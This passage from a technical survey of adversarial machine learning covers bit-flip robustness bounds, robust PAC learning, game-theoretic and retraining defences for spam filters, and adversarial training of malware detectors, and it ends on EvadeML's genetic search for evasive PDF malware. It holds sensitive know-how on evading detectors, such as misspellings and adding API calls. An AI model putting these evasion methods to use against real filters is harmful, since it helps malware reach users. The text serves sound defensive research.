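In a real evasion attack, the altered item is as malicious as the original, so the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. They differ when flips can change the true label. A parity function, for example, labels a vector by whether the number of ones in a chosen set of positions is odd. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that a single flip in that set always changes the label. A classifier that computes the parity perfectly therefore fails on every vector under the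 corrupted-instance definition but on none under the error-region definition.

The choice of definition also matters for ordinary learning algorithms. Diochnos and colleagues tested an algorithm that learns monotone conjunctions, rules that flag a vector if all of certain features are present. It starts by requiring all 100 features and drops any that a malicious example lacks. When the true rule had 20 or more features, the roughly 7,200 random training examples almost never included a malicious one, so the learner kept all 100. A random vector lacks about half of the features, so changing the classifier's prediction takes about 50 flips. Under the error-region definition, the attacker need only supply the missing features of the true rule, about 10 if it has 20.

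### Why errors are close to random vectors

Let D(x) be the number of bit flips from a vector x to the nearest vector that the classifier gets wrong. Diochnos and colleagues prove that when x is drawn uniformly at random from all n-bit vectors, the average of D(x) grows no faster than √n for a fixed error rate, whatever the classifier.

A short derivation uses McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of independent variables. One flip changes D by at most 1. For any such function with average m, the probability of a value t or more below m is at most exp(−2t²/n). Now set t = m. D is m below its average exactly when it is zero, which means that x is itself an error, and this has probability p. So p ≤ exp(−2m²/n), and solving for m gives

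m ≤ √(n ln(1/p) / 2)

With an error rate of 1%, the average distance is at most about 47 flips for n = 961 and about 118 flips for n = 6,087, the number of structural paths used by Šrndić and Laskov's PDF detector. Two random vectors of length 6,087 differ in about 3,000 positions.

Diochnos and colleagues use a different proof, and their bound on the average is larger by p√(n/2), or about half a flip for the PDF detector. Their proof also identifies the best case for the defender. Among sets of a given size, Hamming balls, which contain all vectors within some distance of a center, have the fewest vectors nearby. The defender is therefore best off if the errors form such a ball, for example the vectors with the fewest ones. With n = 961, a random vector has 480.5 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 15.5, and the 1% with the fewest have about 444 or fewer. An average vector is then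 about 36 flips from an error. For large n, this distance is about 1.17√n flips, which is also enough to raise the error rate from 1% to 50%, and twice as many flips raise it to 99%.

The bound rises slowly as the error rate falls. Reducing the PDF detector's error rate from 1% to one in a million would raise the bound from 118 flips to 205. Keeping the average distance above 500 flips would require an error rate below about 2 in 10³⁶, which is too low to verify by testing.

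The derivation needs the features to be independent, but each feature doesn't have to equal 1 half of the time. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove the √n result for all distributions with independent features. They also extend it to many other spaces that have concentration, which means that most points lie close to any set that makes up at least half of the space.

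The definitions in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* require only that a nearby error exist, and the attacker's knapsack problem suggests that finding it may be hard. This difficulty gives little protection when features are independent, because *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) provides polynomial-time attacks whenever the error rate isn't negligible. It may give some protection in other settings. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) describes a problem constructed by Garg and colleagues in which nearby errors exist but no polynomial-time attacker can find them under standard cryptographic assumptions.

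Some classifiers come close to the √n limit. If a classifier divides the vectors into two equal halves, the formula with p = ½ implies that a random vector in one half is on average at most 1.18√n flips from the other. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) proves that for images of d black or white pixels, some linear classifier has an average of at least √d/8 in both directions. It also proves that for some linear classifiers, the most robust image in each class withstands nearly d/4 flips. Classifiers in actual use were much weaker. Flipping one pixel was often enough to make Tesseract, a popular text recognition program, read a different English word.

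### How many examples a robust classifier needs

In PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, an algorithm must, with high probability, produce a classifier with a low error rate from random examples, whatever their distribution. The number of examples may grow at most polynomially with n. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that under the error-region definition, no algorithm can do this for any non-trivial class of rules if the attacker can flip a single bit.

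To see why, suppose that "free" and "prize" always occur together, and that the true rule is either "harmful if it contains 'free'" or "harmful if it contains 'prize'". Both rules fit every example. Flipping one bit produces a message with only one of the words, which the two rules classify differently. However the filter classifies such messages, its error rate under attack is at least 50% for one of the two rules, and more examples won't lower it.

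Under the corrupted-instance definition, a learner formally succeeds if it achieves the best possible error rate, even when that rate is high. If half of the messages contain both words and half contain neither, one flip can turn either kind into a message with only "prize". No filter can tell which kind it came from, so the best possible error rate is 50%. In spam filtering, only the harmful messages change, so a filter that flags any message containing either word catches them all after one flip and blocks no legitimate mail.

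Words that always occur together are an extreme case, but Gourdeau and colleagues show that learning can fail even on uniformly random vectors. Suppose the true rule is one of two monotone conjunctions, each requiring 40 features, with none in common. A random vector satisfies a given rule with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, so a million examples will almost certainly all be benign, and the learner can't tell from them which rule is true. But more than half of all vectors have at least 20 of a given rule's 40 features. An attacker with 20 flips can add the rest and reach a vector on which the rules disagree. Any classifier the learner chooses therefore has an error rate under attack of at least 28% for one of the rules.

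For monotone conjunctions, no learner succeeds with polynomially many examples if the flip budget grows faster than log n. Learning is possible if the budget grows no faster than that, provided one flip never changes a vector's probability by more than a constant factor. Gourdeau presents the group's later results, including a more precise lower bound. The number of examples must grow at least in proportion to 2^ρ, where ρ is the flip budget, so each extra flip doubles the bound. This bound also covers linear classifiers, which include conjunctions as a special case. The logarithmic threshold also holds for decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules that each test a limited number of features. Parity functions are learnable at any budget under the same condition on probabilities, because the learner can identify them exactly.

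Extra information helps only if it covers everything the attacker can do. Gourdeau shows that a learner who can ask for the true labels of vectors near the training examples still needs exponentially many queries to learn conjunctions. If the learner can instead submit a classifier and receive an error within the attacker's reach of an example whenever one exists, many classes become learnable without any assumption about the distribution, including linear classifiers on binary vectors. This guarantee is lost if the search for errors covers even slightly less than the attacker's budget. Iterative retraining uses an attack program to search for errors, but such programs can miss some.

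The corrupted-instance definition leads to much more favorable results. These results use the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way, which determines how many examples ordinary learning needs. *PAC-learning in the presence of adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) defines an adversarial version by giving each classifier a third output, "always wrong", for points from which the attacker can reach both verdicts. For linear classifiers on d real-valued features, both versions equal d + 1 when the attacker can move each point a limited distance in any direction. For other classes, the adversarial version can be arbitrarily larger or smaller than the ordinary one. The proof for linear classifiers assumes that the region of possible changes is convex, so it doesn't directly cover bit flips.

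Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proves that a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension is enough to learn a robust classifier, assuming that some classifier in the class withstands every allowed change. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently prove the same bound and drop the assumption. For any set of changes that the learner knows in advance, robust learning therefore requires no more examples in the worst case than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor.

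Both methods train many classifiers on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. Each classifier is trained to fit all the altered versions of its examples. A single classifier can still misclassify some altered version of a large share of new items, but the classifiers err on different alterations, so a given alteration rarely fools most of them. Montasser also proves that the number of classifiers may have to grow exponentially with the VC dimension for some classes, though not for linear classifiers. When no classifier in the class is robust, the learner is only guaranteed to come close to the best one, which may be as poor as the 50% in the two-word example.

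Robust learning can also be computationally hard even when ordinary learning is easy. Gourdeau and colleagues start with any problem that is hard to learn, repeat every bit 2k + 1 times and append the correct label as one extra bit. An ordinary learner can read the label from the last bit. An attacker with k flips can change that bit but can't change the majority in any group of copies, so a robust learner has to solve the original hard problem. But for continuous data with certain bell-shaped distributions, *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives a robust algorithm for learning linear classifiers that is about as fast as the best non-robust one.

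### Real data and unreachable errors

Real feature vectors are neither uniform nor independent. For Drebin's 545,000 features, the formula gives 1,120 flips at an error rate of 1%, but nearly all the entries in an app's vector are zero. If two apps have 100 nonzero features each, at most 200 flips turn one vector into the other, so a bound of 1,120 is useless.

Dependence between features can make the bound false. Suppose every file has one of two equally common vectors, which differ in 1,000 of 6,087 features, and the classifier is wrong about only one of them. The average distance to an error is 500 flips, but the bound is at most 46. The positive results for small budgets are similarly limited because they require every vector to have some chance of occurring. Drebin's linked SMS and telephony features violate this condition. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether images are concentrated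 enough for their theorem to apply.

The nearest error may also be useless to the attacker. It may be a harmless vector that the classifier wrongly flags, a vector that no working file can have, or one that differs from the original in a bit the attacker can't change. Suppose all of a classifier's errors have a 1 in the first position and the attacker can't change that bit. A malicious item with a 0 there can't reach an error however many other bits the attacker flips, even if the classifier is wrong about a quarter of all vectors.

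If the attacker can change only m of the n bits, the formula for random vectors applies separately to each group of vectors with the same fixed bits, with m in place of n and the group's own error rate in place of p. With 500 changeable bits and an error rate of 1% within the group, the average distance is at most 34 flips, compared with 118 when all 6,087 bits can change. Fixed bits give complete protection to a group that contains no errors, but in other groups they don't guarantee that errors are any farther away.

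## Simulated attacks: computing a robust classifier and testing it on spam

Bounds on bit flips limit what any classifier can achieve, but an operator still has to choose one. Under the adversarial risk criterion, the best weights are those with the lowest total loss after every attacker has responded. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik proposed a way to compute such weights for binary features, the Stackelberg game multi-adversary model (SMA). They later added iterative retraining, which is somewhat less precise but handles far more features. Nearly all tests of both methods use simulated attackers who edit feature vectors.

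### The game as an integer program

The learner's problem is bi-level, meaning that it contains other optimisation problems. The learner chooses the weights w that minimise adversarial risk plus a penalty of δ times the sum of the absolute weights. The risk depends on the vector that each attacker i sends, which solves the attacker's own problem given w. Standard solvers don't accept this form, so Li and Vorobeychik rewrite it as a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and all constraints are linear and some variables must be 0 or 1. They use these variables to express the attackers' decisions.

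They start from a list of candidate attack vectors. For each candidate a, the variable r_a is 1 if the classifier lets the vector through and 0 if it flags it. The variable z_ai is 1 if attacker i picks candidate a, and each attacker picks exactly one. An attacker who minimises cost under a budget (the CMBC model) must pick the cheapest candidate that passes. If c_ai is what candidate a costs attacker i, the pick must satisfy, for every candidate a′,

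cost of i's pick ≤ c_a′i + M(1 − r_a′)

where M is a very large number. When a′ passes, the last term vanishes and the attacker can't pick anything more expensive than a′. When the classifier flags a′, the right-hand side is huge and the constraint has no effect. If the pick exceeds the attacker's budget, the program uses the original item instead.

In the five-word filter example, the spammer has two candidates for the message "free, prize, link". Candidate A deletes "link" and "free", which takes two flips. Candidate B deletes "free" and adds both office words, which takes three. Under the original weights, both score −1 and pass, so the constraint for A rules out B. Under the alternative weights, which give each sales word 2 and ignore the office words, A scores 1 and B scores 3, so both r variables become 0 and the spammer sends the original.

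One obstacle remains. The score of the vector that the attacker picks involves products such as w_j·z_ai, and a product of two unknowns isn't linear. Because z is 0 or 1, a new variable m can stand for the product if it satisfies two pairs of inequalities:

−M·z ≤ m ≤ M·z

w_j − M(1 − z) ≤ m ≤ w_j + M(1 − z)

The upper pair forces m to be 0 when z is 0, and the lower pair forces m to equal w_j when z is 1. The same method handles the products of weights and r variables in the condition that decides whether a candidate passes. The program replaces each hinge loss with a variable that must be at least 0 and at least 1 − y·f(x), and minimisation pushes that variable down to the larger of the two.

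The full program is still far too large, because 30 features give over a billion candidate vectors and every malicious training item is a separate attacker. Li and Vorobeychik reduce the number of attackers by grouping the malicious items into 100 clusters and representing each cluster by its average. In their tests, 80 to 100 clusters were enough for nearly the best error rate. However, the average of several binary vectors usually contains fractions, so a representative attacker's ideal message may have a value of 0.5 for the word "free".

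Constraint generation reduces the number of candidate attacks. The solver first finds the best weights against a few random attacks. A separate program then computes each representative attacker's reply to those weights. It uses a variant of Lowd and Meek's algorithm for CMBC and coordinate greedy search for BECS, the model in which attackers also value looking innocent. The method adds any new replies to the list of attacks and runs the solver again, stopping when the list no longer grows.

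Li and Vorobeychik describe SMA as an exact solution in 2018, but in 2014 they claimed only that the loop reaches a locally optimal one. The earlier claim is safer because the program may compute the wrong loss for weights it rejected. When the loop ends, the list contains every representative attacker's reply to the final weights (if the search for replies is good enough), so the loss for those weights is right. But suppose the evasion an attacker would choose against another classifier scores −0.1, for a hinge loss of 1.1, and the list contains only a less preferred evasion that scores −4, for a loss of 5. The program then overestimates the loss and may reject a better classifier. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, where leaving out an attack can only make the estimated loss too low.

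SMA therefore solves its optimization program exactly for the given clusters and list of attacks, but that program covers only linear classifiers with hinge loss and a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. SMA is also too slow to handle more than dozens of features, according to the 2018 paper, and a real spam filter has thousands.

### Words that can stand in for each other

Counting flips also misses a cheap trick. A spammer who replaces "link" with "l1nk" makes two flips, one deletion and one addition, but the reader understands the message just as well. Li and Vorobeychik call this feature cross-substitution. They give each feature i an equivalence class F_i, which contains the features that serve the attacker equally well, such as synonyms or words that differ in a few letters. The cost function becomes

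c(x′, x) = Σ_i min a_i·|x′_j − x_i|, over all j in F_i with x′_j ≠ x_j

where a_i is the importance of feature i to the attacker. For each feature, the formula looks through the members of its class that have changed and compares their new values with the feature's old value.

Suppose "link" and "l1nk" form a class, each has importance 1, and the spammer replaces "link" with "l1nk". The old value for "link" and the new value for "l1nk" are both 1, so the term for "link" is 0. The old value for "l1nk" and the new value for "link" are both 0, so the term for "l1nk" is also 0, and the swap has a total cost of 0. Deleting "link" without a replacement has a cost of 1, as does adding "l1nk" while keeping "link".

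The five-word filter has no feature for "l1nk" or "fr3e". Even a spammer with a budget of zero can therefore evade it by misspelling both words, which lowers the score from 4 to −1.

This makes a standard practice in machine learning risky. Designers usually discard features that contribute little to accuracy, because a classifier with too many features picks up chance patterns. But discarded words are also places for an attacker to hide. To measure the effect, Li and Vorobeychik ranked words by the difference between their frequencies in malicious and benign items, kept the top n, and trained four types of classifier: naive Bayes, two support vector machines (one linear and one not) and a neural network. A simulated attacker then altered the malicious test items. They used three collections, splitting each five ways into training and test data:

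| Collection | Training items | Test items | Features kept | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 | 2,000 | 5 to 1,000 | Half spam |
| Ling-spam email | 1,158 | 289 | 5 to 500 | Five legitimate messages per spam |
| UCI internet advertisements | 476 | 119 | 5 to 200 | Four adverts per non-advert |

On unaltered Enron mail, the error rate was lowest with a moderate number of features. Under attack, the best number was typically higher. Evasion could account for most of the errors when much of the mail was malicious, and cross-substitution made the increase in errors steeper. In another test on Enron email, Li and Vorobeychik enlarged the classes by allowing substitutions of up to two, three and then four letters. The error rates of all four classifiers rose with the size of the classes. The largest classes seem unrealistic, though, because allowing four letters to change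 makes "free" and "link" equivalent, and a spammer can hardly swap those without the reader noticing.

A simple remedy is to merge each class into one feature, which is 1 if the message contains any member. The filter then treats "l1nk" as "link", so swapping one for the other doesn't help the attacker. This equivalence-based classifier often did much better on Enron email than the Stackelberg filters of Brückner and Scheffer, which assume attackers can shift vectors continuously. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, where an ordinary support vector machine already made few errors.

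SMA had the lowest error of all the methods on all three collections, ahead of the ordinary support vector machine, both versions of Brückner and Scheffer's filter and the merged features. This held both for attackers with a cost budget of 5 and 5 queries and for attackers with a cost budget of 20 and 10 queries. SMA also adapted its feature selection to the attacker. On Ling-spam, it gave nonzero weights to more words as the attacker's query budget rose.

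The comparison favours SMA in one respect, because the attacker in the test used the same kind of cost function and search that SMA was trained against, while Brückner and Scheffer's filters were trained against a different kind of attacker. Also, 5 or 10 queries is far fewer than Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed.

### Retraining on the attacks that succeed

To get beyond a few dozen features, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, leave the learning algorithm alone and change its data. Their procedure, RAD (retraining with adversarial examples), has four steps:

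1. Train a classifier on the current data.
2. Compute the attacker's best response for every malicious item in the original data.
3. Add each response that is not already in the data, with the label "malicious".
4. Return to step 1, or stop if step 3 added nothing.

A small example shows how the rounds build on each other. The training data are a spam message containing "free", "prize" and "link", and a colleague's note containing "link" and "meeting". The spammer will accept one flip. The learner minimises hinge loss plus a small penalty on the absolute values of the weights. Where several classifiers are equally good, the table shows one of them.

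| Round | Nonzero weights | Bias | Spammer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free +2 | −1 | Delete "free" |
| 2 | prize +2 | −1 | Delete "prize" |
| 3 | meeting −2 | +1 | Add "meeting" |
| 4 | free +1, prize +1, meeting −1 | 0 | Send the original |

In each of the first three rounds, the classifier relies on a single word and the spammer changes that word. By the fourth round, the data contain all three evasions, and no classifier with one nonzero weight can fit them. The final classifier gives the spam message a score of 2, and flipping any single feature leaves that score at 1 or more. The colleague's note scores −1 and passes.

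If RAD stops, its final training loss is at least as large as the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier of the same type can achieve. The proof is short. At the end, the data contain every attacker's best response to the final classifier, because otherwise the last round would have added the missing one. The training loss therefore includes every term of this classifier's adversarial risk, plus the losses on the other malicious vectors in the data, which can't be negative. So

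lowest possible adversarial risk ≤ adversarial risk of the final classifier ≤ final training loss

The training loss therefore gives an operator an upper bound on the damage, though the bound may not be tight. In the example, the final training loss is 3δ. A filter that gives "free" a weight of +1 and "meeting" a weight of −1, with no other weights and no bias, has an adversarial risk of 2δ, because one flip can lower the spam's score only from 1 to 0, and the filter still flags a score of 0. RAD misses this solution because its data still contain the old evasions, and the learner tries to give each of them a score of at least 1 even though the spammer no longer has a reason to send them.

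The argument fails if the search for attacks is weak. If the search tries only deletions, it finds nothing after round 3, when the filter relies on the absence of "meeting", and RAD stops with a training loss of 2δ. A real spammer adds "meeting", gets a score of −1 and causes a hinge loss of 2, so the filter's adversarial risk is 2 + 2δ. Stopping early has the same effect. After round 1 the training loss is also 2δ, and deleting "free" gets the message through.

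Reweighting is a less obvious mistake. By round 4 the data contain four versions of one spam message, and an operator might give each a weight of ¼ to keep spam and legitimate mail in balance. The current response then contributes only a quarter of its loss to the total, so the total can fall below the adversarial risk. Li and colleagues point out that removing added items also loses the guarantee. They also assume that each attacker has a single best response. If two attacks tie, the data may contain one while the spammer uses the other.

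A weak search is the most serious of these problems in practice, because finding the best attack can be NP-hard. Li and colleagues use coordinate greedy search with random restarts and extend the bound to cover its failures. If the search misses the best attack with probability p_L for each of B malicious items, the bound on the number of errors grows by about B·p_L, plus a margin for chance variation. With 1,000 malicious items and a failure rate of 1%, their formula adds about 19 errors for a bound that holds with 95% probability. An operator can estimate p_L on small problems, but with thousands of features it is hard to check whether a search has found the best attack.

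Even when the bound holds, it applies only to the training data and doesn't guarantee the same loss on new spam. It also depends on the model of what attackers want.

RAD must stop because there are finitely many binary vectors. Their number is enormous, but in the experiments RAD took only 5 to 20 rounds. It also works with any learning algorithm, including those SMA can't handle.

### Tests on spam and handwritten digits

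Li and colleagues first compared RAD with SMA on Enron email, using 30 binary features, few enough for SMA to handle. They measured the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged items that are malicious. RAD did nearly as well as SMA and ran much faster. An ordinary support vector machine was far less robust than either.

The attacker's strength in these tests depends on a parameter λ. Flipping k features costs the attacker exp(λ√(k + 1)). Going from three flips to eight raises the cost from 7.4 to 20.1 at λ = 1, but only from 1.22 to 1.35 at λ = 0.1, so an attacker with a low λ is willing to flip many more features.

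With 2,000 binary word features, Li and colleagues tested naive Bayes, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network with three hidden layers. Retraining made all four substantially more robust. The neural network was the least robust of the four, although they had found that it withstood attacks better than the linear classifiers when the features were continuous, such as word frequencies. Conclusions about which type of classifier is most robust may thus not carry over from continuous to binary features.

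The experiments also used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. Attackers have no financial reason to evade a digit classifier, but the images show how much an attack has to change. Ordinary logistic regression misclassified altered digits that people could still recognise. Some attacks evaded the neural network only by changing the image until it no longer resembled the original digit. The classes in MNIST are easier to separate than spam and legitimate mail, and ordinary classifiers lost much less accuracy there than on Enron. After retraining, accuracy on both collections hardly depended on λ. In a version with several classes, the attacker tried to get a 1 or a 4 classified as a 2 or a 7, and the retrained classifiers still had near-perfect accuracy.

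Li and colleagues found little sign that retraining made classifiers less accurate on unaltered data, although greater robustness often has that effect. In tests with continuous features, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the originals and were sometimes slightly better. They suggest that the extra malicious examples help the classifier to generalise.

All these tests assume that the learner knows the attacker's cost function. Li and colleagues therefore also tested RAD on Enron email with binary features, training it to expect exponential costs when the attacker's costs were quadratic or allowed free substitutions. RAD still resisted the attacks well, which is useful evidence because it had not been trained to expect substitutions. But only the cost function differed. The assumed and actual attackers edited the same list of features and wanted to make as few costly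 changes as possible.

### Neural networks and malware vectors

Training on attacks also developed in neural network research, where it is called adversarial training. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues applied it to Windows programs in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018). They represented each program as a vector of 22,761 entries, one for each Windows API call in their collection. They used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign programs and a network with three hidden layers of 300 units each.

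Al-Dujaili and colleagues let the attacker add features but not remove them, reasoning that a program keeps working if it gains API calls but may break if it loses them. The attacker has no flip budget, so it can turn as many zeros into ones as seems useful.

The search for attacks uses the gradient, which estimates how much the network's loss would grow if each feature increased slightly. One method temporarily allows values between 0 and 1. It moves each feature by 0.02 in the direction that increases the loss, repeats this 50 times, and then rounds each value to 0 or 1. One version uses the same rounding cut-off for every feature, and another draws a random cut-off for each. Another method keeps all values at 0 or 1 and changes one bit per step, choosing the one whose gradient predicts the largest increase in loss. All of these methods keep the features that were present at the start.

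The network trains on an altered version of each malicious program instead of the original. RAD keeps the originals and all the earlier evasions, and Li and Vorobeychik note that their bound no longer holds when the originals are replaced this way. The tests on 3,800 malicious programs therefore matter more here. The table gives the percentage that passed as benign. The outside attack, an earlier method by Grosse and colleagues, looks for the features that most increase the network's "benign" output. None of these four networks was trained against it.

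| Training data | No attack | Fixed cut-off | Random cut-offs | One bit at a time | Outside attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malware | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Fixed cut-off attacks | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Random cut-off attacks | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| One-bit attacks | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 7.9 | 98.6 |

The network trained on one-bit attacks had an evasion rate of only 7.9% against its own attack but gave almost no protection against the others, so testing it only with the attack used in training would have been misleading. Training with random cut-offs worked best, which Al-Dujaili and colleagues connect to the variety of the training examples. Over the whole of training, it included about four times as many distinct malicious vectors as the undefended network's training, while one-bit training included hardly any more. Still, under the outside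 attack, more than a third of the malware evaded even the best of these networks.

The improvement also raised the false positive rate, from 8.2% for the undefended network to 11.8% for the one trained with random cut-offs. Both rates are far above what operators usually accept.

### People against a filter

Few real spammers run coordinate greedy search. In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion* (2016), Ke, Li and Vorobeychik recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to get spam and phishing messages past a filter. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier with 500 word features and an accuracy of about 91%. For each task, a participant saw one of ten messages and could submit up to 20 edited versions. Versions that passed scored higher the closer they stayed to the original, and the best score determined the pay, between $1 and $5. Participants completed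 482 tasks.

The filter stopped 77% of participants' submissions. In some tasks, Ke and colleagues reversed the filter's verdict at random with a probability of 10%, and the share stopped rose to 82%. If participants had edited equally well in both conditions, the reversals would have lowered the share to about 72%, because the filter caught most submissions and reversing its verdicts at random would let through more spam than it stopped. The noise evidently kept people from learning which edits worked. The average score, on a scale from 10 to 100, fell from 26.9 to 20.3.

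This supports randomised filters for a different reason than the game models do. In those models, the attacker knows the probabilities and responds perfectly, whereas these participants were confused. But a filter that reverses a tenth of its verdicts also blocks about a tenth of the legitimate mail it would otherwise deliver. Ke and colleagues recommend only a small amount of noise and acknowledge that it reduces accuracy.

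The participants used substitutions, but synonyms made up less than 3% of their edits. Replacements that differed from the original word by one or two characters made up more than 45%. Some of these were similar by chance, since many short words differ by only a letter or two, but over 22% of the two-character replacements were not dictionary words, which suggests deliberate misspelling. These edits fit the simulations' letter-based classes better than their synonym classes. When the scoring did not penalise substitutions, average scores rose from 24.0 to 30.1 without noise, but the difference was negligible with noise.

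The experiment also independently supported the warning about discarded features. The ten messages differed in the share of their words that the filter used as features, and messages with a higher share were harder to disguise. In Ke and colleagues' statistical model of the noisy condition, a ten-percentage-point increase in that share roughly doubled the odds that the filter would stop a submission. Because there were only ten messages, other differences between them could explain part of this pattern.

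People searched differently from the algorithms. Coordinate greedy search changes one feature at a time, whereas participants in the condition without noise added or deleted nearly 48 words per submission. They also spent more time on the next attempt after an improvement and less after a string of failures, when more thought might have helped.

Ke and colleagues used the results to build a synthetic spammer. For each feature, a small classifier predicts whether a person would change it next, based on the two previous submissions, the feedback and some personal characteristics. The synthetic spammer reproduced the experiment's averages fairly well, with scores of 29.9 without noise and 20.8 with it. Li and colleagues then put this model into RAD in place of the optimising attacker. The retrained filter caught more of the human participants' submissions than an ordinary support vector machine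 did. Li and colleagues also found that people were much less effective than the automated attacks, and concluded that such attacks probably overestimate the risk in many settings.

That conclusion needs some caution. The participants were not professional spammers, had only 20 attempts and earned a few dollars at most. They also wrote their messages to evade the original filter rather than the retrained one, so the test shows how well the retrained filter handles existing evasion methods, but not how quickly people would find new ones.

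### Edited vectors and real items

Even for spam, where an attacker can easily produce almost any feature vector, none of these experiments measured whether an altered message would still sell anything. Both the cost functions and the scoring for the human participants counted words. Removing the link from a phishing message may change only one feature, but the message can then no longer lead anyone to a fake login page.

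The gap is wider for malware. Al-Dujaili and colleagues did not let the attacker remove features. That rule is a reasonable guess at what keeps a program working, but they ran the attacks on vectors, not programs. A real attacker could also do more than the rule permits, for example by rewriting the code so it no longer needs a suspicious call. Researchers can't find out whether the rule is right by improving the search or using more computing time.

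The human experiment suggests that modelled attackers are stronger than real spammers, but this may not hold for attackers who modify files. The abstract of a talk by Vorobeychik at the University of Southern California's CAIS research center calls feature-space models "a very poor proxy" for attacks on actual PDF malware. Tong and colleagues reached that view by retraining detectors against modelled attacks and testing them with modified files that still worked.

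## Working files: feature-space defences tested on PDF malware detectors

In *How Robust is Robust ML?* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues measured how much protection a PDF malware detector loses when its designers train it against modelled attacks instead of real ones. They published the final version at USENIX Security in 2019.

Tong and colleagues made two hardened copies of each detector by iterative retraining. They trained one, FSR, on feature vectors that a modelled attacker had edited. They trained the other, RAR, on PDF files altered by EvadeML, an attack program that Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) presented in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*. They then ran EvadeML against both copies and the original detector. An evasion counted only if the detector classified the file as benign and the file still behaved maliciously in a sandbox.

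RAR is the baseline. If both copies fail against EvadeML, the detector may be impossible to defend, but if only FSR fails, the modelled attack is a poor substitute for the real one. Tong and colleagues therefore measure FSR's shortfall as RAR's evasion robustness minus FSR's, or zero if FSR does at least as well.

The modelled attacker uses coordinate greedy search to minimise f(x′) + λ·c(x′, x), the relaxed objective from Li and Vorobeychik's BECS model. For binary features, c is the number of flips, so each flip adds λ to the objective. Tong and colleagues tried λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.005. The bound on training loss for iterative retraining applies only to the attacker used in the retraining, so it gives no guarantee against EvadeML.

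### Four detectors

Šrndić and Laskov built the detector SL2013 on 6,087 structural paths. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths with the same or similar meaning, which its designers hoped would make evasion harder. The version of Hidost in the experiment has 961 binary features.

PDFRate looks at a file's content and metadata instead, including its size, author's name, creation date, and the positions and counts of certain keywords. Only 135 of its 202 features are publicly documented, so Tong and colleagues used an open-source approximation with just those. They tested it in two forms. PDFRate-R uses real-valued features, rescaled so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. PDFRate-B records only whether each feature is present.

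All four are support vector machines that score a file by its similarity to stored training examples:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ·yᵢ·exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Here xᵢ is a stored example, yᵢ its label (+1 or −1) and αᵢ its weight, while γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For binary vectors, the squared distance ‖x − xᵢ‖² equals the Hamming distance. SL2013 and Hidost use γ = 0.0025, so the similarity between two files halves for about every 277 features on which they differ. Unlike a linear filter, this classifier does not give each path a fixed weight.

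The original PDFRate used a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote. Tong and colleagues chose the support vector version to make the comparison with the structural detectors more direct, so their PDFRate results are for a closely related detector, not the original.

### The files and the sandbox

The data come from Contagio, a public malware archive. The training set had 5,586 malicious and 4,476 benign PDFs, and the ordinary test set had 5,276 malicious and 4,459 benign. EvadeML could use only a small part of the data because it needs malware that reliably does something observable in the sandbox.

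Xu and colleagues had already searched 10,980 malicious PDFs for suitable files. Only 1,414 showed malicious network activity when opened in Acrobat Reader 8.1.1 on Windows XP. They attributed the low number to imperfect network simulation and to malware that may detect sandboxes. After repacking the files and removing duplicates and broken ones, they had 1,384. They kept the 500 that both of their target detectors recognised as malicious. These files, called seeds, are the starting points for attacks.

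Tong and colleagues had 400 of the seeds in their training data and 100 in their test data. They randomly chose 40 of the 400 to generate attacks for RAR and used all 100 test seeds to measure robustness. The two sets share no files, but the files in them are similar. According to Xu and colleagues, 333 of the 500 seeds exploit an Acrobat Reader vulnerability catalogued in 2007, and the other 167 exploit one catalogued in 2009. The tests therefore don't show that a detector trained on attacks generated from the 40 seeds can cope with newer malware.

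The sandbox also affects the results. It records which internet hosts a file looks up and which web addresses it requests, and a variant counts as working if it shows the same behaviour as its seed. Xu and colleagues ran every seed ten times to check how consistent these records were. For each kind of record, a seed produced its most common result in 95% of runs on average, but the least consistent seed did so in only 50%. Some working variants will therefore look broken, which makes the detector seem more robust than it is.

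The sandbox can also count a variant as working when it isn't. It has no real internet connection, so a variant can request the right address and still fail at a later stage that nobody observes. Xu and colleagues treat attempts to download and run further malware as sufficient evidence that the malicious code has executed. In earlier experiments, they used a tool that recognised malicious code without running it in a real PDF reader, and many of the apparent evasions wouldn't have worked. The sandbox is much more reliable, but only for malware that uses the network.

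### An attacker that searches by trial and error

EvadeML has no access to the detector's weights or training data, but it can submit files and receive their scores, and it has some benign PDFs to take material from. It uses genetic programming, a search method modelled on mutation and natural selection. It starts with randomly altered copies of a seed. Each alteration deletes an object, inserts one from a benign file or swaps one for another. The program runs every copy through the sandbox and the detector, discards those that no longer work, favours those with more benign scores and alters them again.

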